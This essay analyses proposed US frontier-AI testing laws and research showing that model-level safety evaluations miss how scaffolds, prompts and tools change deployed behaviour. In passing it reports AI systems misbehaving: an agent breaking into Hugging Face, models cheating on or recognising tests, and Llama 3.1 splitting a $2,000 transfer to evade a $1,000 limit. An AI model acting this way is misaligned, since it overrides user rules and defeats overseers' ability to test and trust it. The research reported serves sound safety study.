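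Hashim and colleagues add that the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That overstates the similarity, because a developer can legally decline the current review but would break the law under MONITOR by going ahead without approval.

In September, Schiff praised the idea of "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" and wanted the law to require every company to have them (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). A House proposal would instead place government staff inside the companies.

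### The SAFE AI Act draft

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, which would cover frontier models, on November 19. They published a discussion draft about two weeks later.

Under SAFE, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test each model before internal or external deployment. MONITOR's approval comes at release, when a company's staff may already have been using the model for months.

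Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. A developer would also be liable for unintended actions its model took against third parties, such as an agent breaking into another company's computers without being told to.

Beyond testing, the draft would let CAISI make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

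The act's weak point is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately. If Congress passed the act in March 2027, government evaluators would arrive around September 2028.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law. The proposal is the only one of the current three with sponsors from both parties, now that Obernolte has held back from sponsoring the new FRONTIER. It is also the least advanced, since nobody has formally introduced it.

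### Who would have to give the order

Two further proposals are mainly about stopping models, and they put the decision in very different hands.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports, citing Politico's October account, that independent evaluators would periodically examine developers and their models. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, but no official could suspend one alone. The danger would have to be imminent and on roughly the same scale as in FRONTIER. This would protect developers better than FRONTIER, which lets the secretary act first and defend the decision afterwards. It would also be slower in an emergency, though how much slower would depend on the judge.

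The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, sponsored by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require developers to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a system to slow down or shut down. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it. Two days before the sponsors introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach happened during an internal test with an unreleased model, and the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing.

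### What is law

Of the regimes in the table, only the EU, Chinese and US state rules are legally binding. The federal government's testing arrangements are voluntary, and none of the federal bills has become law.

| Regime | Status, early December 2026 | Duty to test | Duty to admit an outside tester | Duty to disclose | Power to delay or block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements and the June order (US) | Voluntary | None | None; access by agreement | None | None in the order itself; other laws may supply one |
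| White House Accord (US) | Voluntary promise | Promised internal controls | Promised external auditor | None outside the company | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | None | None; access by consent | None | None |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Law | Yes | When the Commission decides to evaluate; most Code signatories' models also get outside evaluators | To the Commission | Stop order |
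| China's Interim Measures | Law | Yes | Yes, the regulator | To the regulator | Approval before public launch |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Law; New York's and Illinois' start in January 2027 | As the company's own published framework provides | Illinois only, an auditor | To the public and the state | None |
| FRONTIER Act | July bill in committee; revision not yet introduced | As the company's framework provides, with federal minimum requirements | Auditor for large developers, licensed verifier for the largest | To the public and the Commerce Department | Stop order |
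| MONITOR Act | Introduced December 3 | Yes, to win approval | Yes, independent verifiers | To the regulator, as approval implies | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes, against government standards | Yes, government evaluators inside the company | Incident reports and other transparency duties | Secretary can block release; emergency halts |

The bills have little time left in this Congress, which ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

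The next Congress will be friendlier to the sponsors, but they will still need Republican votes. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats at no fewer than 259 seats in the House, enough to pass a bill there without Republican help, and at 56 in the Senate, where it normally takes 60 votes to end debate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Trump has "bristled at anything that could hinder the industry", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A mandatory federal regime therefore needs either his signature or a good many Republican votes, so it matters to the sponsors whether Obernolte returns to FRONTIER and whether any other Republican joins Maloy.

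## Should testing be compulsory?

Whether those Republican votes are worth chasing depends on whether compulsory testing would do better than what companies already accept. Mike Sexton gives the fullest recent argument that it would, in a memo for the think tank Third Way (Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*). Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, an essay from the spring of 2026, and Senator Schiff supply the rest. Put together, the argument has four steps:

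- Competition punishes a developer that is more careful than its rivals.
- A developer can refuse a voluntary tester, or admit the tester and ignore the result.
- Test results that stay secret protect nobody outside the company and the government.
- The law should therefore make testing a duty, with consequences for a developer whose model fails.

### Does competition punish caution?

Schiff told a conference in October that there was "too much profit motive, too much of a collective action problem" for companies to police themselves, MeriTalk reported. In a collective action problem, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by pressing on. For example, a developer that spends two extra months on safeguards risks losing customers to one that doesn't.

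Developers describe their position in much the same way. Anthropic used to promise that it would keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its rivals did. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July no longer makes that unconditional promise, because if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause in frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support one. But Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from a group that campaigns on AI risk, notes that all three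 would require several companies, in countries including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms that others could verify.

This is good evidence that developers believe the premise or find it useful, but weaker evidence that it is true. Anthropic admits in its own policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", and a company that wants to get out of an expensive promise has a reason to blame its rivals. Developers can also sometimes afford to be cautious. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public although no law required it to, and it reported in February that it had unilaterally introduced stricter safeguards against biological misuse at reasonable cost. The premise therefore seems to hold for long pauses and very expensive safeguards, but much less for a month of outside testing.

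The Just Security essay responds to the Mythos example by arguing that the public was "relieved—rather than protected", because the next company to build such a model might release it quickly or publish the weights.

### What developers do when testing is optional

Sexton objects that under a voluntary scheme developers can "walk away at any time", but in the United States they have mostly stayed. Five leading developers had agreements with CAISI by May, and Sexton acknowledges that most labs cooperate. The closest case to a refusal was in Britain, where Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1. No developer in the American scheme is reported to have released a model over CAISI's objections, though the results are secret.

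In *Kicking the Tires* (2026), Dean Ball, a think-tank fellow, and Kevin Frazier, who teaches law in Texas, give two reasons for companies to take part in voluntary testing. A lab that skipped federal testing would face bad headlines if its model then featured in a wave of cyberattacks. A voluntary scheme is also, they argue, the one most likely to "keep a mandatory one off the table". Companies would lose this second reason if Congress permanently ruled out mandatory testing.

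Testers also have to be careful with a developer that can withdraw their access. "You have to stay on their good side," said Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Chan thinks this dependence leads to short testing windows and limited access.

Developers have a poorer record on written promises than on attendance. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of 16 signatories had kept them. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%, and eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights from theft. The scores measure disclosure at least as much as conduct, because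 only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything and companies have good reason to keep their security arrangements private. But the White House set up no way to check compliance, so outsiders can't tell whether those eleven companies protected their weights without disclosing it or did nothing.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded a different set of documents, the frameworks for managing catastrophic risk that developers promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Twelve developers had published one, and six others had promised one but not published it. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, then calculated a weighted average. Anthropic scored highest with 34%,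 Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

A severe standard only partly explains those marks. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. Many frameworks lost marks for wording such as "may consider" in passages about stopping development.

Stelling and colleagues graded only the text, so a company's score depends on how well it writes its policy and may not match how careful it is. xAI's framework promised to share test results, but the company then released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy it has since replaced.

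The Future of Life Institute's index assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the graders share the institute's long-standing worries about AI, so other experts might have graded more generously. Mistral replied that the method penalises developers of open-weight models, whose customers add their own safeguards. The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold, a finding that depends less on the graders' outlook.

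Developers, then, generally take part in tests, which cost them little, but back away from promises to stop, which could cost them a great deal. This gives the second premise, as it stands, only modest support, because it is evidence more about what happens after a bad result than about whether a test takes place.

### Secret results

The insurer from the earlier example can't find out how the model behind its underwriting agent did in government tests. The August framework is secret. CAISI used to publish reports on how safely some systems performed but has stopped, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, and in August members of Congress began asking why. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* objects that, under the June order, the body that sets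 the standard also applies it, and no outsider with the right expertise can catch its errors.

Confidential test results can still protect people. If CAISI privately tells a developer that its filter lets dangerous requests through, and the developer repairs the filter, the public is safer. Ball and Frazier also describe a way for confidential findings to reach the people who need them. CAISI would warn CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. If CISA's director concluded that a significant incident was about to happen, the director could use an emergency fund to help local governments and companies find and fix weaknesses. Some results ought to stay secret, because publishing a list of attacks that work would help attackers.

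Outsiders still can't tell whether a test protected them, and making testing compulsory doesn't fix that by itself. Testing is compulsory in China and the EU, but the results go mainly to the regulator. Secrecy is a reason to require disclosure, which Congress could do whether or not it also made testing compulsory.

### Consequences for a bad result

Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that "merely reviewing a model without consequence" is not meaningful oversight. By contrast, OpenAI proposed in June that CAISI should have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but should only recommend changes. The developer would decide what to do and publish the findings and its response.

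Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviews OpenAI's proposal provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan accepts that publicity and the threat of lawsuits could keep developers honest about most risks, but for the worst ones they come too late, since damages paid after a biological attack do not undo it. Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic proposed a regime modelled on aviation safety, under which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed. The Just Security essay uses stress tests for banks as its model instead. Under that approach, regulators would leave training and internal testing alone and could order a pause only when the developer wanted to release the model widely.

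Sexton points out that Washington already has a veto in practice, as the case of Fable 5 shows. By his account, another company found a way around Fable's safeguards and told officials who had taken no part in earlier evaluations, and the export directive followed. Officials issued no such order for GPT-5.5, which he considers about as capable. When the administration lifted the restrictions on Fable, it did not say what had made the model safe. On this view, Congress is choosing whether the veto will have rules. This is probably the best argument for a statute, and it doesn't depend on competition or on anyone refusing a test. But a statute would end these ad hoc decisions only if it also limited the other powers that officials can use.

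### Objections to compulsion

Ball and Frazier argue that the president has no legal power to compel testing. They think courts would reject attempts to stretch the main emergency-powers and communications statutes to cover it. The most likely source of such a power is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which President Biden used in 2023. It lets the president prioritise defence contracts, subsidise critical materials and collect information from industry, and Ball and Frazier conclude that none of these powers covers forcing a company to hand over a model. They seem to be right, but their argument has no bearing on whether Congress should require testing.

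Trade secrets are a more practical worry. Ball and Frazier warn that companies will stop cooperating if they expect leaks. How much a leak would hurt depends on what the law makes companies hand over. A tester can often work through an API while the weights stay with the developer. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would also require information about training, safety tests and deployment plans, which would be valuable to a rival. Companies can also abuse secrecy. Khan thinks the redactions OpenAI's proposal allows are broad enough to cover almost anything, and suggests that developers file a complete copy confidentially with a regulator. That seems a tolerable risk if the copy is well guarded.

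Compulsion may also make companies less frank. California can fine developers up to $1 million for breaking their own published frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. Developers might also search less thoroughly for problems that could block a launch. The little evidence available, at least on documents, points the other way. The Future of Life Institute found that five developers published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But those frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds or properly independent audits, so the law may have led companies to write longer frameworks without making much stronger commitments. Lawmakers could address that by specifying what a framework must contain.

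Compulsory testing could also let the largest companies end up running the system. Khan describes audits and evaluations as a "tollbooth" for a start-up that is about to reach the frontier. CAISI would have to develop its tests with the companies' help and recruit from their staff, so a neutral statute resting on industry benchmarks becomes "in effect, an industry regime". A high threshold would spare most start-ups, and published methods and cooling-off periods for staff would help limit the companies' influence. Voluntary testing has the same weakness. METR, for example, receives computing credits from companies whose models it tests.

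Foreign models are a harder problem for compulsory testing. An American law can cover a Chinese company that sells access to its model in the United States, just as the EU's Act covers American companies, but it can't do much about weights that anyone can download. A companion bill from Gottheimer would keep Chinese open-weight models off federal devices, but everyone else could still use them. If foreign models are several months behind, a 60-day review still gives defenders a head start. If they are equally capable, the review mostly holds back the companies that obey it. A national law can solve only the domestic part of what Schiff called a global collective action problem.

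As for delay, Sexton concedes that frontier models appear every few months, while reviews by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can take years. A fixed review period does less damage than that comparison suggests. Suppose a developer finishes a model every four months and each review takes two. If the developer works on the next model during each review, customers get every model two months late but still get one every four months. That delay matters a lot if a rival's models aren't reviewed, but not much otherwise. Sexton would reduce its effect further by giving trusted defenders of critical infrastructure early access.

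### Can the testers keep up?

The usual protection against delay is a deadline. Under the American AI Security Act, the National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before deployment, but they could go ahead if the government missed the deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. OpenAI's proposal would also let developers go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan objects that such a gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

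Suppose a proper review takes ten specialists one month, and the agency has thirty specialists. Nine models arrive on October 1. The agency reviews three in October and, using the extension, three more in November. The other three go on sale at the end of November without government testing. A developer with something to hide would therefore have a reason to submit its model when the queue was longest.

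CAISI is poorly equipped for this work. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, while Sexton puts it at $15 million. A new director appointed in April left within days, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent agency now fills in. The draft Great American AI Act would provide $100 million a year, the sum Sexton also recommends, but Khan expects the centre would still be short of people because industry pays experts so much more.

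Private testers told Axios last summer that some of them now get days instead of weeks with a model before release. They often share a single connection to it with other testers, and a usage cap stops them from running long tests. The best models score so highly on routine cybersecurity tests that the scores no longer distinguish them. EquiStamp, a testing company, received a request for a harder version, in which models would have to exploit serious unpublished flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said that each such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 on a market where Russia and North Korea also bid. Fifty would cost $2.5 million to $5 million, a quarter to a half of CAISI's annual budget as reported by the Associated Press.

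Chan added that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when they are being tested. A law could give testers full access to a model, and time that starts only once they have that access, but it could not give them a test that shows how the model behaves when it sees no sign of being watched.

There is also disagreement about who should do the testing. Gottheimer says that private testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviewers. Sexton sees private firms as a way to avoid political interference but fears that they could become "rubber stamps" for the labs that pay them. Khan doubts that the country needs a private testing industry, since there are only about five frontier developers.

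Khan would also replace automatic permission with a limited extension when the tester is late. Understaffing would then delay developers, which would give them a strong reason to lobby for a bigger CAISI budget.

### The comparison with drug approval

Sexton and Hatheway both compare AI models with medicines. A company can't sell a new drug until it has run trials under the regulator's rules and shown that the drug is safe. Software can go through a similar process. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, counts more than 1,250 medical devices with machine learning that the FDA had authorised by early 2025, about three-quarters of them in radiology. The FDA can recall a device that goes wrong, and Rost rates its accountability as strong.

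Those devices do narrow jobs, however. Reviewers can check a program that looks for tumours on scans against cases where doctors know the answer. The FDA had authorised no generative AI device. Sexton wants the reviewers to decide whether a frontier model is safe to release. A drug trial is manageable because it tests whether a drug is safe for particular patients with a particular illness, but a frontier model has no single job, and the insurer's underwriters and a would-be poisoner can use the same one.

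Rost argues that recent AI models, unlike pills in a drug trial, can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, and that even full access to the weights and training records doesn't solve this problem. His ratings are one analyst's judgements, and he acknowledges that he can't separate the effect of more capable systems from that of weaker institutions. But Chan, who has worked as a tester, reports the same difficulty with testing.

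The timing of drug trials doesn't suit AI either. A drug regulator can wait for results because the molecule will be the same in five years, but more powerful AI models come out before a comparable study finishes. Anthropic (2026) described running into this problem when it tried to find out whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. The models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but this did not show that the risk was high. It then supported a long laboratory study, the closest thing to a clinical trial, and the results were ambiguous.

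Comparing AI models to drugs understates the case for compulsory testing in one respect. A bad drug mainly harms the people who take it, but a model that helps somebody build a weapon can harm people who never used it. In this respect, a nuclear plant or a failing bank is a closer parallel.

### Facts, and who pays for mistakes

Better information would settle part of this dispute. Nobody outside government and the companies knows whether developers act on CAISI's findings, how long a sound test takes, or whether secrets have leaked from past tests. CAISI could answer much of this without publishing anything useful to an attacker. As the state laws take effect, it should become clearer whether fines make companies vaguer.

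Information won't settle what to do when a test is late, or is inconclusive, as Anthropic's biology tests were. There has to be a rule for whether the model can be released in the meantime. Releasing it could harm people who had no say in the decision, while delaying it hurts the developer and its customers, such as a hospital that could have used the model to find security holes in its own network.

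The conflict would remain even if everyone agreed on the numbers. Suppose a 60-day delay costs a developer and its customers $500 million, and the extra time has a 1% chance of preventing $50 billion of harm to others. The expected loss is $500 million with or without the delay. But the developer would bear its share of the loss from every delay, usually with no harm prevented, while without the delay the public would rarely suffer harm, but that harm would be catastrophic. OpenAI's proposal and the American AI Security Act put the risk of a late review on the public, Khan's extension shifts some of it to developers, and Sexton's rule that a model must pass review before release shifts nearly all of it to them.

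American voters appear to lean towards caution. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. But that is a view about development in general, and people may feel differently about a delay to a product they are waiting for.

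## What a test of the model leaves open

Congress could require every developer to submit its models, give CAISI enough staff to test them, and stop letting models through when a review is late. The testers would still have examined only the model underneath the insurer's underwriting agent, not the agent itself. The case for oversight in use therefore starts with the claim that a result for a model does not carry over to every system built on it.

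### Same weights, different behaviour

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) expresses the behaviour of a deployed system as B = f(M, S, C). M is the model's weights, S is the prompt, memory, tools and other parts around the model, and C is the setting, including who uses the system and who supervises it. A test of the model fixes S and C, usually at a bare question and answer, so it can't determine B for any other prompt, tool or setting.

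In their example, two clinics use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model and shows its first reply. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The clinics will get different advice, and no test of the weights could predict the difference, because both use the same weights.

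The logic is sound, but it proves only that two systems can differ, which few people dispute. A regulator could ignore the differences if they were usually tiny, so the argument depends on how large they are.

Vishwarupe and colleagues ran a small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, in which they kept the weights fixed and changed only the system prompt. Of the four prompts, one set up a plain chatbot, one told the model to ask clarifying questions first, one told it to propose a plan and wait for approval, and one told it to state its confidence and assumptions and explain how the user could check the answer. Each model answered 15 medical, legal and technical questions under each prompt, which made 180 transcripts. Two raters, who didn't know which prompt had produced each transcript, scored each one from 0 to 2 on qualities such as how much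 it helped the user check the answer.

On questions that left out something important, Opus's average score for helping the user check rose from 0.42 with the plain prompt to the maximum of 2.00 with the prompt written to encourage such help. GPT-4o scored 0.33 with all four prompts. Llama did best with the plain prompt, at 1.25, and scored 0.50 with the prompt written to encourage help, although with only 12 answers per prompt the drop may be due to chance. So a prompt that fixes a fault in one model may do nothing for another. If the insurer moved its three pages of instructions to a cheaper model, it would have to test again whether they worked.

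### How much a scaffold changes

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran a much larger experiment with six leading models from early 2026. The questions came from standard tests of four things: social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user has expressed), and whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. The models answered the questions in four ways:

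- Directly, with no scaffold.
- In a loop that let the model use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search.
- With a second copy of the model criticising the first draft.
- Through "map-reduce", a scaffold that splits a question into smaller ones, sends each to a separate call of the model and combines the replies.

Gringras scored 60,112 answers. The share that counted as safe was 75.9% with no scaffold, 75.1% with the loop, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. The loop and the critic made almost no difference, and both stayed within the two-point margin Gringras had set in advance. Map-reduce produced one extra unsafe answer for about every 14 questions.

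Gringras also calculates that the choice of scaffold explains only 0.5% of the variation in the results, against 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. The 0.5% gives less support for relying on model tests than it seems to, because each answer counts as either safe or unsafe and most of the variation lies between one question and the next. Even a seven-point drop in one set-up out of four therefore accounts for only about 0.5% of the variation.

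The averages also hide large changes in opposite directions. With map-reduce, the share of questions on which Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average over the five models in that part of the study changed by 0.4 points, so a tester who published only that average would have misled both companies' customers.

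Part of the map-reduce loss came from a fault in the scaffold. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and the scaffold usually left the answer options out of the smaller questions. When Gringras put the options back, four of the five models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and the fifth, Llama, recovered nothing. So not all of the drop reflects a change in how safe the models are. But a company using this scaffold would still have the fault, and testing the model alone would not have revealed it.

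The format of the questions mattered as well. Gringras put 220 questions to five models, both as multiple choice and as open questions. The share of safe answers on bias was 94.3% with multiple choice and 99.2% with open questions, and on sycophancy it was 33.7% and 53.3%. On general knowledge the models did worse with open questions. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model in one format and Opus 4.6 in the other. An answer key marked the multiple-choice replies and another AI model marked the open ones, so the gaps reflect differences in marking as well as in the models' behaviour. In use, though, the insurer's agent won't be answering multiple-choice questions. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) uses this kind of sensitivity to wording to argue that a model's answers to a questionnaire are a poor guide to what an agent built on it will do.

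Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested. Leaving Opus out of the analysis reduces the map-reduce loss to 5.6 points, so the main result still holds, but another team ought to repeat the work with software built a different way.

### Tools and instructions

Gringras's models mostly answered questions, but an agent that can act has more risks to test for. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two older open-weight models the same requests to transfer money with and without a payment tool, under a rule that no transfer could exceed $1,000. Without the tool, Llama 3.1 never suggested breaking the rule. With it, the model broke the rule or tried to in 63% of ordinary cases, and in 85% of cases where the request described the transfer as an internal adjustment. In one example,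 the model refused to send $2,000 when it could only write text, but with the tool it sent two payments of $1,000, which the rules also prohibited.

The comparison is a little unfair, because a model without a payment tool can only break the rule in what it says. Mistral 7B, the other model, obeyed the limit in every ordinary case, and newer models may well do better than either. But a tester who had only talked to Llama 3.1 would have given it a perfect score.

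Small changes in instructions can also affect whether a model makes forbidden tool calls. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six more recent models in simulated workplaces such as a law office and a pharmaceutical company, mostly with requests designed to get round the models' safeguards. They changed only a few sentences at the end of the system prompt. One version told the model to check that an action was authorised, and another encouraged it to use its tools freely. Across the versions, the share of cases in which the model made no forbidden tool call varied by 21 percentage points for the least affected model and 57 for the most affected. An insurer with a long queue of applications could easily add a sentence encouraging tool use without thinking of it as a safety decision.

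*HarnessRisk* (2026) found that the choice between ready-made scaffolds also matters, as attacks on the same model could succeed more than four times as often with one scaffold as with another. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents, found that the choice of scaffold affected the safety of stronger models more than that of weaker ones, which often did harm whatever the scaffold. If that pattern holds, a test of the model alone will become a worse guide to safety as models improve.

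### What the usual benchmarks measure

Developers could argue that their published scores already cover much of this. To check, Vishwarupe and colleagues audited 16 well-known benchmarks. Two outside coders read each benchmark's documentation and scored the benchmark on eight features of how people and systems work together, such as whether it tests a system's ability to remember what a user said earlier.

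None of the 16 benchmarks measured whether a system helps its user check an answer. Only one earned even partial credit for measuring whether the user can steer how the system does its work. Four tested longer exchanges, but each covered a different part of the subject, so a developer could do well on one and learn little about the other parts.

The eight features come largely from research on how people use computers, and Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that a list drawn from another field would have produced a different audit. Their corpus consists of public benchmarks and doesn't include the cyber and biology tests that CAISI and the British institute run. The audit is therefore a good reason to distrust a general claim that a model is "aligned" or "safe", but a much weaker reason to distrust a finding that it can't write a working cyberattack.

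### One model, 192 configurations

Suppose the insurer keeps the model version that passed its tests in March and changes only the settings it controls. It has four system prompts: one each for new customers, renewals and landlords, and one for busy weeks that tells the model to clear the queue quickly. It can switch each of its three tools on or off, which gives eight combinations. It can cap the policies the agent may issue alone at $100,000, $500,000 or $1 million, and it can turn the referral of unusual cases to a human underwriter on or off. That makes 4 × 8 × 3 × 2 = 192 configurations of one approved model.

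Some of the 192 configurations are the same in practice, because a limit on policies makes no difference to an agent that can't issue any. Removing the duplicates leaves 128. But four prompts is a very low number, since a prompt can be any text, and each new one adds 48 configurations to the 192.

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) illustrate in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* how much work it takes to test every combination. They built an agent that had to find and operate specialist scientific models, and varied the information it received, how it reasoned, how firmly the prompt asked it to check its work, how much time it had, and which of three models it ran on. That produced 432 configurations for each of four tasks, and the study took more than 18,000 runs. They had to repeat configurations because, among runs that made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variation in scores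 was between runs of the same configuration.

For the insurer, ten runs of each of 100 sample applications in every configuration would mean 192,000 runs. At 90 seconds a run, that would take 200 days one after another, or two days with 100 copies of the agent working side by side. A single company could manage that, so the number of configurations isn't really an obstacle for the insurer, but it is for a government tester, who would have to do the same for every firm that uses the model.

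The tester's bigger difficulty is not knowing what to test. In March, a tester could try the model with the developer's filters on and off, with a cautious prompt and a hurried one, and with a made-up tool that commits money under a tight or a loose limit. These tests would probably catch a model that splits payments to get round a limit. Vishwarupe and colleagues want laboratories to agree on a fixed set of scaffolds so that results can be compared across models. Gringras recommends that models meant for use as agents be tested in at least one scaffold that breaks up the task, such as map-reduce. A release gate could include both proposals.

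No sample in March could include what only the insurer knows: the wording of its instructions, the contents of its customer records, what its applicants write, and whether the underwriter reads the referred cases or approves them without reading. The developer receives the prompt and the descriptions of the tools with every call, so it could learn some of this in October. It still wouldn't see what the insurer's software does with a request to issue a policy.

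### What the insurer could test

Companies already test their own systems through trials and usage figures, but Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that companies still need outside help because such figures measure what the company wants from the system. The insurer's figures might show how many policies the agent issues in an hour, but probably not whether applicants could spot a mistake in their own quotes.

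*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) describes a stricter test. It covers six kinds of paperwork task from regulated finance, such as extracting terms from a fund document or checking that a list of transactions adds up to the closing balance. Four models did each task in three configurations. In the first, the model only performed the task. In the second, it also had to cite its sources, state its confidence and decline when the document gave no answer. In the third, it did all that, then reread and corrected its output. Ahuja ran each of the 72 combinations three times and judged the results against two standards.

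The first standard, that of a sales demonstration, required every item to be right in a single case, and 57 combinations met it. The second, meant for real use, required 99% accuracy across all runs, the same answer to the same input, genuine citations, and lower stated confidence when the answer was wrong. Only 32 met it. Of the 25 that met only the first standard, 22 were not accurate enough. The other three were accurate but gave different answers on different runs, which nobody can see in a single run.

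The same model could do well on one task and badly on another. One open-weight model got 92.7% of items right overall but only 31.9% on the balance-checking task. Adding a rereading step to the plain configuration more than doubled the time taken and, if anything, slightly lowered accuracy. Requiring citations and stated confidence was more useful, because a human reviewer could then check about half the output instead of all of it, and errors stayed within a 1% tolerance in 17 of 20 cases.

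These are one practitioner's standards, and most of the documents were artificial and tidier than real ones. Ahuja also found an error in one answer key, which had marked two models' correct answers as wrong. The insurer would face the same risk, since its answer key would depend on someone knowing the correct price for each sample house.

### The worst-case reply

Developers do not need to test all 192 configurations if a single test covers the worst of them. Capability tests on models with weakened safeguards aim to do this, which makes them a better answer to this problem than the scores developers publish. Gringras points out that Anthropic, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already uses scaffolds in such tests, though not for the published bias and sycophancy scores.

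Testing the model works well for dangerous knowledge. If experts with every advantage can't get a model to give useful help with a pathogen, adding an insurance prompt and a claims database won't make it able to. One result then covers all 192 configurations and those of every other customer. Dangerous knowledge also poses the harms governments fear most, which is a strong reason to keep testing models before release whatever else a government does.

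Such a score is still only a lower bound, though, and changes other than a better scaffold could also raise it. In Wiedmann and colleagues' experiment, the information an agent received affected its score more than the size of the model did. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

More seriously, the reply is reassuring only if tests show that the model can't do the dangerous thing. Anthropic's models had already passed most of its quick biology tests, so their worst case was no longer clearly harmless. Once a model has a dangerous ability, safety depends on refusals, filters and access controls, which can work differently from one system to another. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) found that putting a model inside software for scientific research did not reliably preserve its refusals, although the newest model tested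 barely changed when the harmful requests were direct. Testers of a model with a dangerous ability therefore have to go back to testing configurations.

Knowing a model's worst case doesn't help with ordinary errors. With a bad enough prompt, any model will misprice every house, so the worst case is about equally bad for all of them. The insurer needs to know the error rate in the configuration it uses. With sycophancy, it also isn't clear which configuration is the worst, since map-reduce made Opus more sycophantic and Llama less so.

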